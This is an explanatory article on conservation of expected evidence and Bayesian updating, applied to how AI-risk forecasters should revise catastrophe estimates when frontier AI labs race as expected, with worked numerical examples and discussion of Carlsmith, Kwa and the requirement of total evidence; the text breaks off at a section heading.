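# How far to update when AI labs race as expected: conservation of expected evidence and the answer "already priced in"

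## What is conservation of expected evidence, and what does "already priced in" claim?

Conservation of expected evidence is the rule in probability theory that someone about to learn something new cannot expect it, on average, to make them more or less confident of a claim. The rule matters to people who forecast the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), because they predicted many of the events they follow. Some of them expected AI companies to race one another, and the companies then did. The question is how much seeing this happen should have changed their minds.

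An episode from 2026 shows the difficulty. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop developing its models if they outpaced its safety procedures, as Shapero reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026). Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the change for a year, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), and readers argued with him in the comments. One of them, I.M.J. McInnis, sharply criticised the company's leaders but was not angry about the weaker policy itself, saying "that was priced in". Another commenter doubted that most people would have predicted the change.

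McInnis used "already priced in" to explain a lack of anger, which doesn't imply that there was nothing to learn. People often apply the phrase to beliefs too, and then two intuitions conflict. A view that passes a test seems to deserve more confidence, but someone who expected the event seems to have nothing left to learn from it. A little arithmetic shows how far each intuition is right.

### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

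A commuter who has just moved to a new town is 90% sure that the local train line is reliable. That 90% is the commuter's prior, the probability given to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. Suppose a reliable line runs on time on 95% of mornings and an unreliable one on 60%. The train is on time on the first morning, and the probability the commuter now gives to the same claim is the posterior.

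Of 1,000 such towns, 900 would have a reliable line, and 855 of those would have a punctual train this morning. The other 100 would have an unreliable line, and 60 of those would have a punctual train. The commuter's train was on time, so the commuter is in one of these 915 towns. Of those, 855 have a reliable line, so the posterior is 93.4%. If the train had been late, the commuter would have been in one of the other 85 towns, 45 of which have a reliable line, and the posterior would have been 52.9%.

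These numbers depend on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a punctual train the ratio is 95 to 60, or about 1.6. For a late train it is 5 to 40, or one eighth. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the posterior odds, so odds of 9 to 1 that the line is reliable become about 14 to 1 after a punctual train and 9 to 8 after a late one. If the ratio is exactly 1, the belief does not change, however dramatic the observation.

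### The rule and its derivation

Write H for the claim, E for the observation, and P(H|E) for the probability of H once E is known. H can be true together with E or true without it, and those two probabilities add up to the probability of H. That gives the first line below, and the other two follow from it:

1. P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)
2. P(H)P(E) + P(H)P(not E) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E), because P(E) and P(not E) add up to 1
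3. 0 = [P(H|E) − P(H)]P(E) + [P(H|not E) − P(H)]P(not E)

Line 1 is already the rule. The prior, on the left, equals the average of the two possible posteriors, on the right, each weighted by how likely it is. Line 3 is the same rule written in terms of changes in belief. Each square bracket holds the change that one outcome would cause, and the weighted changes sum to zero.

The commuter's numbers satisfy conservation of expected evidence. Before the first morning, there is a 91.5% chance of a punctual train, which would raise the belief by 3.4 points, and an 8.5% chance of a late one, which would lower it by 37.1 points. Multiplying each change by its probability gives about 3.15 points in each direction, so they cancel.

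The lopsidedness has a general cause. The prior of 90% is an average of the beliefs that would follow a punctual morning and a late one, weighted by how likely each is. Since nearly all the mornings are punctual, the average must lie close to the belief that would follow a punctual morning, while the belief that would follow a late one can lie much further away. Anyone who thinks they will probably see weak evidence in one direction must therefore also think it possible, though unlikely, that they will see strong evidence in the other.

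The rule requires the expected change in a belief to be zero, but any single change can be large. Someone who is 50% sure of a claim and about to run a decisive test knows that their belief will soon move to nearly 0% or nearly 100%. The rule permits this because the possible results average out to 50%. It rules out the forecast "I am at 50% now and I expect to be at 70% next year", because someone who can foresee the higher number has reason to adopt it now.

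The probabilities in the average are also the person's own. A railway employee who knows that tomorrow's train will be punctual can predict that the commuter will grow more confident, but the commuter lacks that knowledge and doesn't break the rule by failing to predict it. Following the rule also doesn't make a prior good, since a commuter who started at 20% or at 99% could satisfy all three lines equally well. Finally, the rule describes an ideal reasoner, and real forecasters are not ideal.

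### Yudkowsky, von Spee and the older names

The name comes from *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI. He derived the rule in three lines much like the ones above and presented it as the general law behind the maxim that absence of evidence is evidence of absence. If finding something would support a claim, then looking for it and not finding it must count against the claim, at least a little. One of his examples was the suspicion during the Second World War that Japanese Americans were hiding a network of saboteurs. He pointed out that anyone who took the lack of sabotage as a sign of such a network would have to treat actual sabotage as evidence against one.

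Yudkowsky's main illustration comes from Friedrich von Spee, a German Jesuit who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 anonymously published an attack on the trials, the *Cautio Criminalis*. In the extract *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting*, von Spee followed a poor woman he called Gaia through the courts. The judges counted a bad life as evidence against her, but also a good one, since witches try to seem virtuous. In prison, her fear showed a guilty conscience, and her calm showed the boldness typical of witches. If she answered the charges well, her eloquence became a new charge. Under torture, rolling eyes meant that she was searching for her demon lover, and a fixed stare meant that she had found him. If neighbours heard that someone had denounced them, fleeing proved their guilt, and staying meant that the devil was holding them there.

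Suppose a judge starts out thinking Gaia is 10% likely to be a witch, and that either a good life or a bad life would raise this to 20%. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by the probability of each answer, is then 20% whatever those probabilities are, but it should equal the prior of 10%. So either the judge already believed 20% before asking about her life, or at least one of the two inferences is wrong. If one answer raises the probability, the other has to lower it.

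In the prison scene, von Spee pointed out that either behaviour was natural in an innocent woman. She would be afraid because she had heard about the tortures, or calm because she was confident of her innocence. In modern terms, the judges had left out half of the likelihood ratio, the probability of the behaviour if she was not a witch. If that is about as high as the probability of the same behaviour in a witch, the ratio is close to 1, and neither fear nor calm is much evidence either way.

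As a confessor, von Spee attended many trials and saw that the judges had an answer ready for every branch of each dilemma. An observer at a single trial would hear only one branch of each and might find it plausible. Yudkowsky wrote that this is why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment. He also warned that explaining away an awkward result weakens the support that the opposite result would have given. If the commuter decides that reliable lines also run late quite often, a late train becomes weaker evidence against the line's reliability, but a punctual train becomes weaker evidence for it, by exactly the amount that keeps the two in balance.

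The mathematics is much older than the blog post. Statisticians call it the law of total expectation, or the law of iterated expectations. For example, the average height in a school equals the average of its class averages, weighted by class size. Probabilists call a rational person's successive probabilities for one fixed claim a martingale, which is a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down without any drift that the gambler could foresee.

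The reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, is closely related to conservation of expected evidence. It says that if I learn that tomorrow I will think rain 70% likely, I should think it 70% likely today. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, describes van Fraassen's principle as forward-looking and as being about learning, or favourable changes of belief in general. A person who expects to be drunk or misled tomorrow has no reason to defer to tomorrow's opinion. Conservation of expected evidence is likewise limited to changes of mind that come from taking in evidence correctly.

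### From share prices to forecasts

"Priced in" is an expression from the stock market. Suppose a company is about to report its profits. Its shares will be worth £110 if the report is good and £60 if it is bad, and investors think a good report is 90% likely. Ignoring interest and any reward for bearing risk, they will pay £105 a share today. A good report will raise the price by only £5, because investors have already paid for most of the good news. A bad report will lower it by £45. The arithmetic is the same as in the commuter example, with pounds in place of percentage points.

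Someone who says an event was "already priced in" to a forecast implies both that they gave it a high probability beforehand and that their wider forecast already reflected that probability. The first can be true without the second. An investor may feel sure that a company will report good results and still not buy the shares. Similarly, someone may have assumed that AI companies would abandon costly promises, yet estimated the danger from AI as if the promises would hold. That person expected the event but hadn't priced it in, so they still need to revise their estimate when it happens.

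Even well-expected news moves the price a little, as the gap between £105 and £110 in the share example shows. Only news that was certain beforehand would call for no change at all. Saying that an event was priced in also implies something about the alternative. If the abandonment of Anthropic's commitment was priced into McInnis's view of the company, then a decision to keep the commitment at great cost should have improved that view a good deal. If that decision would not have improved it, there was nothing to price in.

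Anyone can look up a share's price on the day before the report, but few people keep such a record of their opinions.

### What racing is, and why forecasters care about it

A frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, is racing when it moves faster or relaxes its safeguards because a rival might otherwise get ahead. This definition depends on motive, so a lab is not racing if it releases a model early to please its customers or drops a safeguard because it was badly designed. Outsiders can observe speed and safeguards, but they usually have to infer the motive.

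Companies sometimes come close to saying that competition motivated a decision. In February, Anthropic explained, in a statement Shapero quoted, that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Karnofsky put more weight on design flaws in the old policy, so the motive is debatable even in this case.

Racing worries people because it can push every company into conduct that none would choose alone. One question Karnofsky addressed described a world in which each company "wishes it could be more careful, but rushes due to pressure from others". The questioner called this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side gains by acting selfishly, though both would be better off if neither did. Karnofsky thought the present situation did not even fit that model, since some companies close behind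 the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, restraint by one lab may achieve very little.

Checking whether a powerful AI system is safe and learning how to make it safe both take time, and a race leaves less time for both. Racing therefore affects a person's catastrophe forecast, which is their probability that advanced AI causes a disaster on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control. One commenter under Karnofsky's post said that unless the race to superintelligence stops, there is an unacceptable chance that it kills everyone. Karnofsky told another critic that he does not think a race is inevitable, and that measures other than slowing down can also reduce the risk significantly, in some circumstances by more.

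They disagree about how much more probable a catastrophe is with a race than without one. If a race made no difference to the danger, news of one would be no evidence about catastrophe, even to someone who was completely surprised by it. If a race makes catastrophe much more likely, someone who has long expected a race should have had a high catastrophe forecast well before it began.

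## How far can an expected event move a forecast?

Imagine a forecaster who thinks it 90% likely that the frontier labs will race, and who puts the probability of catastrophe at 40% if they race and 10% if they don't. Weighting those two figures by how likely each case is gives a catastrophe forecast of 37%. If the labs then race as expected, the forecast rises by three points to 40%, and if they don't, it falls by 27 points to 10%.

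The rise would have been small whatever the forecaster believed about the effects of a race, because anyone who gives an event a 90% probability can learn only a little from seeing it happen.

### The ceiling

The limit follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives it in a form equivalent to this:

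P(H|E) = [P(H)/P(E)] × P(E|H)

The last term is the probability of the event if the claim is true. Like any probability, it cannot be more than 1, and putting 1 in its place gives the largest posterior that the event could produce:

P(H|E) ≤ P(H)/P(E)

An event that someone thought 90% likely can raise their probability for a claim to at most its old value divided by 0.9, which is an increase of one ninth. A claim at 9% can therefore rise to at most 10%, and one at 37% to at most 41.1%.

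Counting possible futures gives the same limit. Out of 1,000 futures, the labs race in 900 and a catastrophe happens in 370. When the race begins, the forecaster can discard the 100 futures without a race. Even if all 370 catastrophes were among the remaining 900 futures, the probability of catastrophe would be only 41.1%. A forecast reaches this limit when the claim cannot be true unless the event happens. Here the forecast rises only to 40%, because 10 of the 370 catastrophes happen without a race.

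The forecast also has a floor. The probability of no catastrophe starts at 63%, and seeing a race can raise it by at most a ninth, to 70%. So a forecaster who starts at 37% and sees a race they thought 90% likely must end up between 30% and 41.1%, whatever their theory of racing. If there is no race, the forecast could move anywhere from 0% to 100%, because only 100 of the 1,000 futures lack a race, and a catastrophe could happen in all of them or in none.

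According to the encyclopedia, if a claim predicts two events equally well, the event that seemed less probable beforehand supports the claim more. The table shows a similar effect for four people who agree that catastrophe is 40% likely with a race and 10% likely without one, but disagree about how likely a race is.

| Prior on a race | Catastrophe forecast beforehand | Change if the labs race | Change if they do not |
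|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | +15 points | −15 points |
| 70% | 31% | +9 points | −21 points |
| 90% | 37% | +3 points | −27 points |
| 99% | 39.7% | +0.3 points | −29.7 points |

Once the race begins, all four are at 40%. The person who moved by 15 points is now as worried as the person who moved by 0.3, but was much less worried a month earlier. How far people move after an event shows how much it surprised them, so it is a poor guide to how dangerous they think the situation is.

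The table covers only whether the labs race. It leaves out how hard they race, which can surprise a forecaster who expected them to race.

### Being sure of the event and thinking it irrelevant

The rises in the table all come from one formula, which follows from the rule that the prior is the average of the possible posteriors:

P(H|E) − P(H) = P(not E) × [P(H|E) − P(H|not E)]

When an expected event happens, the forecast moves by the chance the forecaster had given to it not happening, multiplied by the gap between the two conditional forecasts. For the forecaster who gave the event a 90% chance, that is 10% of 30 points, or three points. The move can be small because the event was strongly expected or because the two conditional forecasts are close together.

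Suppose two people hear that the labs are racing and neither changes a catastrophe forecast of about 40%. One was 99% sure of a race and thinks it makes catastrophe four times as likely. The other thinks catastrophe is 40% likely with or without a race. Only the first had priced the race in. If the labs had agreed to hold back and had done so, the first person's forecast would have fallen by almost 30 points, while the second person's would not have moved.

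How big the gap should be depends on facts about AI, not on probability theory. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which the gap is very large. Three labs progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule limits how much computing power each lab spends on making its models more capable, it takes 69 months and the probability is 4.1%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and offers the results as an illustration, not as estimates of the real risk.

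Someone who adopted both of Gan's figures and thought a race 90% likely would start with a forecast of 67.9%. Seeing the race would raise that forecast by only 7.1 percentage points, even though Gan's two figures are about 71 points apart. Someone who finds racing terrifying but fully expected it should still hardly change their forecast.

The gap can also be negative, because some people think that going faster makes the outcome better. One of their arguments is "hardware overhang". If companies always run the most capable AI that the world's computers can support, progress stays gradual and society has time to adapt. If they wait, unused computing power builds up, and a later breakthrough could use all of it at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone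 Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI that needed much of the world's computing power might soon find algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand faster ones run. They add that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave overhang as a reason for speed in 2023 and then undermined his own case by rushing to build far more hardware.

Gan's model also includes a case in which slower development is more dangerous. The model separates the danger of having a capable system in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which comes with each advance. If only the monthly danger exists and it is the same at every level of capability, slower development means more months of exposure. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. More firms make the race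 more dangerous. Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on the size of the market. With few firms it may improve safety, according to an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), because each firm can put more resources into safety as well as speed.

Unlike all of these, Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally is compatible with thinking that a world without any race would be much safer.

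Someone who thinks a race lowers the risk of catastrophe should update in the opposite direction. Suppose they put catastrophe at 20% with a race and 40% without one, and give the race a 90% chance. Their forecast starts at 22%, falls to 20% if the labs race and rises to 40% if they don't. News of a race should then make this person slightly less worried and the original forecaster slightly more worried, without either making a mistake in probability.

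### The direction of a change can be predictable

Conservation of expected evidence allows people to predict which way their opinion will probably move, though many think it forbids this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith corrected the misreading in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), an essay about people who grow more frightened each time a better AI model appears. He cited the blogger Scott Alexander as having described the rule this way, and thought that some of Yudkowsky's public comments suggested the same misreading, although Yudkowsky's original post did not.

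In Carlsmith's counterexample, you are 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election, and you are about to open a newspaper that will settle it. You should be 99% sure that your confidence will rise to 100%. You can't adopt the 100% in advance, because there is a 1% chance that the newspaper will lower your confidence to zero. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is still 99%.

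You can sometimes predict which way evidence will point even when it won't be decisive, as in the example of the commuter's trains. Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect new evidence to push them towards what they already believe. On this view, someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely should expect to become less worried over the years. If they grew steadily more worried instead, that would be a warning that something in their reasoning is wrong.

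He also described an exception, which he owed to the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat on a river, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, you think there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your probability of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. You therefore have an 80% chance of passing that point without seeing a sign, which would raise your probability of dying to 10%. You can expect to become more worried about dying even though you think you probably won't die.

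The rise from 8% to 10% is the largest possible, since 8% divided by 80% is 10%. The forecast reaches that limit because only the waterfall can kill you on this river.

The forecaster at 37% is in a similar position. They think a catastrophe is less likely than not, but they are 90% sure of becoming more worried, because a race will probably become apparent before anyone knows whether it ends badly. In Grace's second example, you plan a long drive that might still fall through. Your probability of having a car accident today rises gradually as the departure time approaches, then falls gradually during the drive as less of the road remains.

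These examples depend on when the evidence arrives. If you could hear from a mile away whether the waterfall was big, you would probably hear that it was small, and your worry would fall sooner. Carlsmith thought it an open question how much early warning AI will give. He also pointed out that the boat example justifies only a two-point rise. Someone who misses the sign and jumps to 50% must have learned something else on the way or not believed their earlier figures.

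### Limits on large rises

Conservation of expected evidence also limits how likely a large rise in probability can be. Carlsmith says that nobody should give more than a 1/x chance to their probability growing x times. A doubling can be at most 50% likely, and a tenfold rise at most 10% likely. Suppose someone at 5% thought they had a 60% chance of reaching 10%. Even if their probability fell to zero otherwise, their expected future probability would be 6%, so they should already have been at 6% or higher.

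This reasoning compares today's belief with the belief on one later date, but a forecaster might reach a high probability and come back down before then. Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, covers that case. As Ramdas and colleagues explain in *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), it means that a gambler who starts with one unit of money and plays fair games has at most a 1/x chance of ever holding x units. The same limit applies to a rational person's successive probabilities, since they too form a martingale. Someone at 5% should therefore see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 50%.

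These limits are strict for very small probabilities. Carlsmith used the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate that the risk was one in five million. Someone with that forecast should be at least 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%. If an impressive new model would raise it that far, and such a model is at all likely to appear, the forecast is too low today.

There is no matching limit on how likely a large proportional fall can be. A forecaster who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% can think it 80% likely that this figure will halve to 5%, as long as it rises to 30% in the other 20% of cases. But the limit does apply to the probability of survival. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe gives survival a 0.01% chance, and can think it at most 1% likely that this figure will ever reach 1%.

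In a 2021 report, Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that highly capable AI systems would be developed by 2070, and a 5% chance that they would cause an existential catastrophe by then. Dividing 5% by 65% gives 7.7%, so to be consistent, his estimate of catastrophe could rise no higher than that if such systems arrived. He realised that he would be much more frightened than that if he were facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion. Soon afterwards he more than doubled his estimate of catastrophe. By his own rule, he should have given such an increase less than a 50% chance beforehand, and he allowed that his first estimate may simply have been wrong.

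He warned against using the rule to avoid admitting such mistakes. If your earlier figure was foolish, it is better to say "oops" and adopt a sensible one than to keep your estimate low for consistency. He also imagined someone pressed to state the probability that the next president will be a potato. The person says one in 10^50 and, a moment later, one in 10^40. This change doesn't imply that the person received very strong evidence, because neither number expressed a real belief.

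In a more recent case, most of the change came from correcting a method. Liam Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, reported a catastrophe forecast that had risen from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year. The 1/x limit would put the chance of such a fivefold rise below one in five. But the part of the estimate built from specific claims about AI had risen only from 37.5% to 42.2%. The rest of the rise came from Robins's decision that the earlier article had been wrong to shrink its result more than tenfold to allow for bias and expert views. The limit applies only to changes caused by evidence, so it does not apply to most of this rise.

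### Runs of confirmations

A single expected event can move a forecast only a little, but several can add up to a larger change. Suppose the forecaster at 37% predicts five further steps in a race and thinks each one is 90% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The probability that all five happen is 0.9^5, or about 59%. None of the steps would surprise the forecaster much, but there was a 41% chance that at least one of the predictions would fail.

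The ceiling for the whole run is 37% divided by 59%, or 62.7%. The forecaster could reach it in five small steps, from 37% to 41.1%, 45.7%, 50.8%, 56.4% and finally 62.7%, each raising the forecast by no more than a ninth of its previous value. After ten such events the ceiling would be above 100% and would no longer restrict the forecast.

The forecast could reach 62.7% only if a catastrophe were impossible unless all five events happened, which few people believe. A more moderate calculation uses the likelihood ratio from the opening example, where a race happened in 97.3% of the futures that ended in catastrophe and 85.7% of the others, a ratio of about 1.14. If each of the five events were separate evidence of that strength, the forecast would rise from 37% to about 52.5%.

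Someone can say "already priced in" five times and be right each time that the news was unsurprising, but if they round each small update down to zero, their forecast will end up 15 points too low.

How far several expected events can move a forecast depends on whether they are independent. A lab that brings forward a model's release will probably also shorten its testing and book an earlier launch event, so anyone who knows the release date learns little from the other two. If five events nearly always occur together, the probability of the whole set is close to 90% rather than 59%, and the ceiling falls back to about 41%. The forecaster needs to consider how likely each event was given the ones already seen, rather than how likely it looked at the start.

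### "Just update all the way"

A forecast that rises slowly for years is open to the objection that anyone who can see the trend should move straight to where it ends. Carlsmith quoted a tweet by Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, with the advice to "just update all the way, bro".

*Somewhat against “just update all the way”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, answered that a long, steady rise in a forecast can be rational. Its example was someone who believes that AI will cause a catastrophe unless a researcher finds a way to make it safe, and that this discovery could come at any time. Each month without a discovery is slightly bad news, so the person's forecast of catastrophe drifts up. A discovery would send it sharply down, and the small chance of that large fall balances the likely small rises.

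Suppose a solution has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, spread evenly over them, and catastrophe is certain without one. The forecast of catastrophe starts at 50%. If no solution has arrived, it rises to 52.6% after one year, 66.7% after five and 90.9% after nine. A plot of the first five years would show a smooth rise toward 100%. But a person who jumped to 100% at the start would be wrong half the time, because in half of these futures the solution arrives and the forecast falls to zero.

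A large, sudden update is sometimes right. The post gives the example of a person who thinks AI can't be dangerous because of one particular obstacle. If that obstacle disappears, they should give up the whole conclusion at once rather than retreat slowly from one objection to the next.

A comment under the post offered a third explanation for a steady rise, that the same evidence is being counted more than once. You might hear that one person after another has become convinced of some technical claim, and move a little towards it each time. If they were all convinced by the same piece of evidence, which you have never seen, you have counted it many times and may already be too confident. The right correction is then to move back down, and following the trend to its end would make the error worse. News about AI companies carries this risk, since one decision by one lab can reach a reader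 as an announcement, a newspaper report and a week of angry posts.

The shape of the line doesn't distinguish these cases, and the post's author thought that outsiders can rarely tell whether someone else's forecast should jump, because people seldom share their full reasoning. Forecasters can check whether any event would have sharply lowered their own forecast, and how likely they thought that event was. If there was no such event, the slow rise was not rational, and they still have to work out whether they were updating too slowly or counting the same evidence twice.

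### How often a forecast should move

Although single expected events move a forecast very little, Thomas Kwa argued in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that small changes should be common. He imagined a forecast that starts at 50% and goes up or down by one percentage point at a time, with equal chances, until it reaches 0% or 100%. On average this takes 2,500 steps. If the evidence arrived evenly over ten years, the forecast would move by a point four or five times a week.

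When a forecast follows conservation of expected evidence, the average squares of its separate changes add up to the average square of its total change. A forecast that starts at 50% and ends at 0% or 100% moves 50 points in total, and 50 squared is 2,500. Each one-point step contributes 1 to that sum, so a forecast that moves one point at a time needs 2,500 steps on average. Ten-point steps contribute 100 each, so it would need only 25 of them.

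For the forecaster at 37%, the squares of all the moves the forecast makes, in percentage points, should add up to 2,331 on average (37 times 63) by the time it is known whether a catastrophe happens. Finding out whether the labs race contributes an average of 81, or about 3.5% of that total, because it has a 90% chance of moving the forecast three points and a 10% chance of moving it 27. The rest must come from other news, including news about how the race unfolds.

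A commenter named Lawrence objected that the result depends heavily on how evidence arrives. In his extreme example, a catastrophe is 50% likely, could strike at any time in the next ten years, and gives no warning. The forecast falls by about a tenth of a point in a typical week, and most likely never moves by more than a point in any week unless the catastrophe happens. He also noted that an average can mislead. Someone who starts at 1% takes 99 one-point steps on average, but half the time the first step takes them to zero and they stop.

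Kwa and Lawrence then agreed in a joint summary that some reasonable models produce a one-point change in most weeks and others do not, and that Lawrence's no-warning model almost never fits a sufficiently clever observer. Kwa thought frequent small changes make sense for AI, while Lawrence was unsure whether this holds for most people. Both advised against aiming for a quota of updates, since fixating on individual news stories is a poor way to forecast. Another reader used the same arithmetic and found that they had been updating too often. Their forecast had been moving by five points every one to three weeks, but under the model, a move of that size should happen a little less than once a month.

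The sum of squares also applies to someone whose forecast has not moved. A person who has stayed at 37% through years of news, calling all of it priced in, must still eventually move all the way to 0% or 100%. They must expect to get there in a few large jumps, or to learn little until the catastrophe happens or can no longer happen.

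## Can the direction be expected and the degree still be news?

A forecaster who gives a 90% chance to "a race" is counting many different races as one event, from those in which the labs bring a few releases forward and shorten some tests to those in which they abandon most of their safeguards. Suppose the forecaster who puts catastrophe at 37% splits the 90% into a 60% chance of a mild race, in which catastrophe is 30% likely, and a 30% chance of a severe race, in which it is 60% likely. The other 10% is still the chance of no race, in which catastrophe is 10% likely.

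| What the forecaster learns | Probability beforehand | Catastrophe forecast afterwards | Change from 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labs raced | 90% | 40% | +3 points |
| They raced mildly | 60% | 30% | −7 points |
| They raced severely | 30% | 60% | +23 points |
| They did not race | 10% | 10% | −27 points |

Splitting the race into mild and severe doesn't change the earlier figures. Of 1,000 futures, 600 have a mild race and 300 a severe one, and 180 in each group end in catastrophe. The 100 futures without a race add another 10 catastrophes, for a total of 370. The average of the three posteriors, weighted by how likely each case is, is therefore still 37%.

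A mild race confirms the prediction that the labs would race, but it still lowers the forecast of catastrophe. The starting figure of 37% allowed for the possibility of a severe race, which a mild race rules out. A mild race happens in 49% of the futures that end in catastrophe and in 67% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 0.73. Knowing only that the labs raced would raise the forecast slightly, because the ratio for a race of any severity is about 1.14.

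The forecaster can learn more from how hard the labs race than from whether they race at all. Finding out whether they race contributes 81 to the expected sum of squared changes in the forecast, and finding out how hard they race contributes another 180. Someone who says that the race was priced in may be right that the labs were expected to race, but have overlooked how much the forecast could still change depending on how hard they race.

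### The requirement of total evidence

After a mild race, the forecaster can truthfully say "the labs raced", which points to 40%, or "the labs raced mildly", which points to 30%. To choose between them, the forecaster can use the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1950 requirement of total evidence, which tells people to base a probability on all the relevant evidence they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that Carnap placed this rule in the methodology of induction, the advice on how to use inductive logic. The logic gives a correct probability for any evidence put into it, but only the probability based on a person's total evidence gives that person fair odds for a bet.

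Deductive logic has no such requirement, as the philosopher Patrick Suppes pointed out in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*. A conclusion that follows from some premises still follows if you add another premise. In probabilistic reasoning, however, one more fact can reverse the direction in which the evidence points.

In 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. In his example of a bet on a racehorse called Eclipse, one probability of winning is based only on the fact that the champion jockey will ride, and another is based on much more information about the race. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the answer that I. J. Good published in 1967 and shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had given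 a similar one in 1931.

Hosiasson's example was a playing card lying face down. The chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3 in 13. You look closely and notice a mark on the back, and you know that only 1 in 5 of the marked cards are court cards. Suppose someone offers you a ticket for £1 that pays £4.60 if the card is a court card. Without looking at the back, you would value the ticket at £1.06 and buy it. After seeing the mark, you would value it at 92p and refuse.

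Good proved that looking at evidence before choosing never lowers the expected value of your choice, as long as looking takes no money, time or effort. A person who looks can still do whatever they would have done without looking, and will do something else only when it seems better. Looking raises the expected value unless the same choice would be best whatever they saw. Good extended the argument to evidence that people already hold by treating it as a record they can consult under the same condition.

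The same argument applies to a forecaster who notes only that the labs raced. Their estimate stays at 40%, which is 10 points too high after a mild race and 20 points too low after a severe one. Any decision that depends on the difference, such as how much to give to safety research, will be based on the wrong probability.

Suppes also doubted, on practical grounds, that anyone could list their total evidence as Carnap imagined. Statisticians often leave out part of their data because using all of it would be too unwieldy. A forecaster can't list everything they know about the AI industry, so they need a way to tell which details they can safely leave out.

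### Surprising details can be uninformative

A detail matters if its probability differs between the claims that the forecaster is comparing. How improbable it was overall is a separate question.

Suppose a race is under way, and the forecaster, who is at 40%, thinks the race is twice as likely to be mild as severe. They put the chance that a lab will drop an important safety commitment this year at 40% if the race is mild and 80% if it is severe. A dropped commitment is therefore twice as likely in a severe race, which is a likelihood ratio of two. When a lab drops one, the two kinds of race become equally probable, and the forecast rises from 40% to 45%.

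The news report also names the lab and the day. With four labs and 250 working days, there are 1,000 possible combinations. If the kind of race makes no difference to which combination occurs, this one had a probability of 0.04% in a mild race and 0.08% in a severe one. The second probability is still twice the first, so the forecast is still 45%. The forecaster had given the broad event a 53% chance and the detailed one a chance of about one in 1,900, but should update by the same amount on either. Failing to predict such details, or the exact wording of the announcement, is no reason to change the forecast.

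Some details do change the ratio. Suppose the lab was the most cautious of the four, and the forecaster had given it a 5% chance of dropping such a commitment in a mild race and a 25% chance in a severe one. The ratio is then five, and the forecast rises to about 51%. Which lab it was matters here because this one is much more likely to drop its commitment in a severe race than in a mild one.

Peter Epstein (2016) argues in *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Requirement of Total Evidence* that uninformative details are a problem for the requirement itself. He adapts an old example about a lake that holds either mostly large fish or mostly small ones. You net a large fish, which seems to be evidence that most of them are large. But you have also caught one particular fish, whom you name Asha, and she was equally likely to swim into the net whatever the size of the other fish. Epstein argues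 that the requirement forces you to use the more specific fact that you caught Asha, and so to conclude, absurdly, that you have learned nothing about the lake.

The difficulty goes away if you keep both the fish's name and its size. Say there are 100 fish, of which either 80 or 20 are large. The chance of catching a large fish is 80% or 20%, a ratio of four. If you had no idea of Asha's size beforehand, the chance of catching her and finding that she is large is 0.8% or 0.2%, which is also a ratio of four. Adding the name makes the catch a hundred times less probable in both cases, so the strength of the evidence doesn't change. You lose the evidence only if you describe the catch as "Asha" and leave out "large".

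Other philosophers have defended the requirement. Paul Draper argued in *In Defense of the Requirement of Total Evidence* (2022) that Epstein's counterexamples fail on at least one natural reading of the requirement. Martin Barrett and Elliott Sober, in *The Requirement of Total Evidence* (2022), found a flaw in Epstein's analysis of the example that interested them most.

Epstein proposed that people should describe the result of a chance process only in terms that were available before they saw it. This is a useful habit for forecasters, because someone who defines "mild" and "severe" in advance can't redraw the line afterwards to suit what happened. As a strict rule, however, it would exclude too much evidence. If a lab deleted its own safety test results to meet a launch date, that would be strong evidence of a severe race, even though few forecasters would have had a category ready for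 it.

### How economists separate the expected part from the surprise

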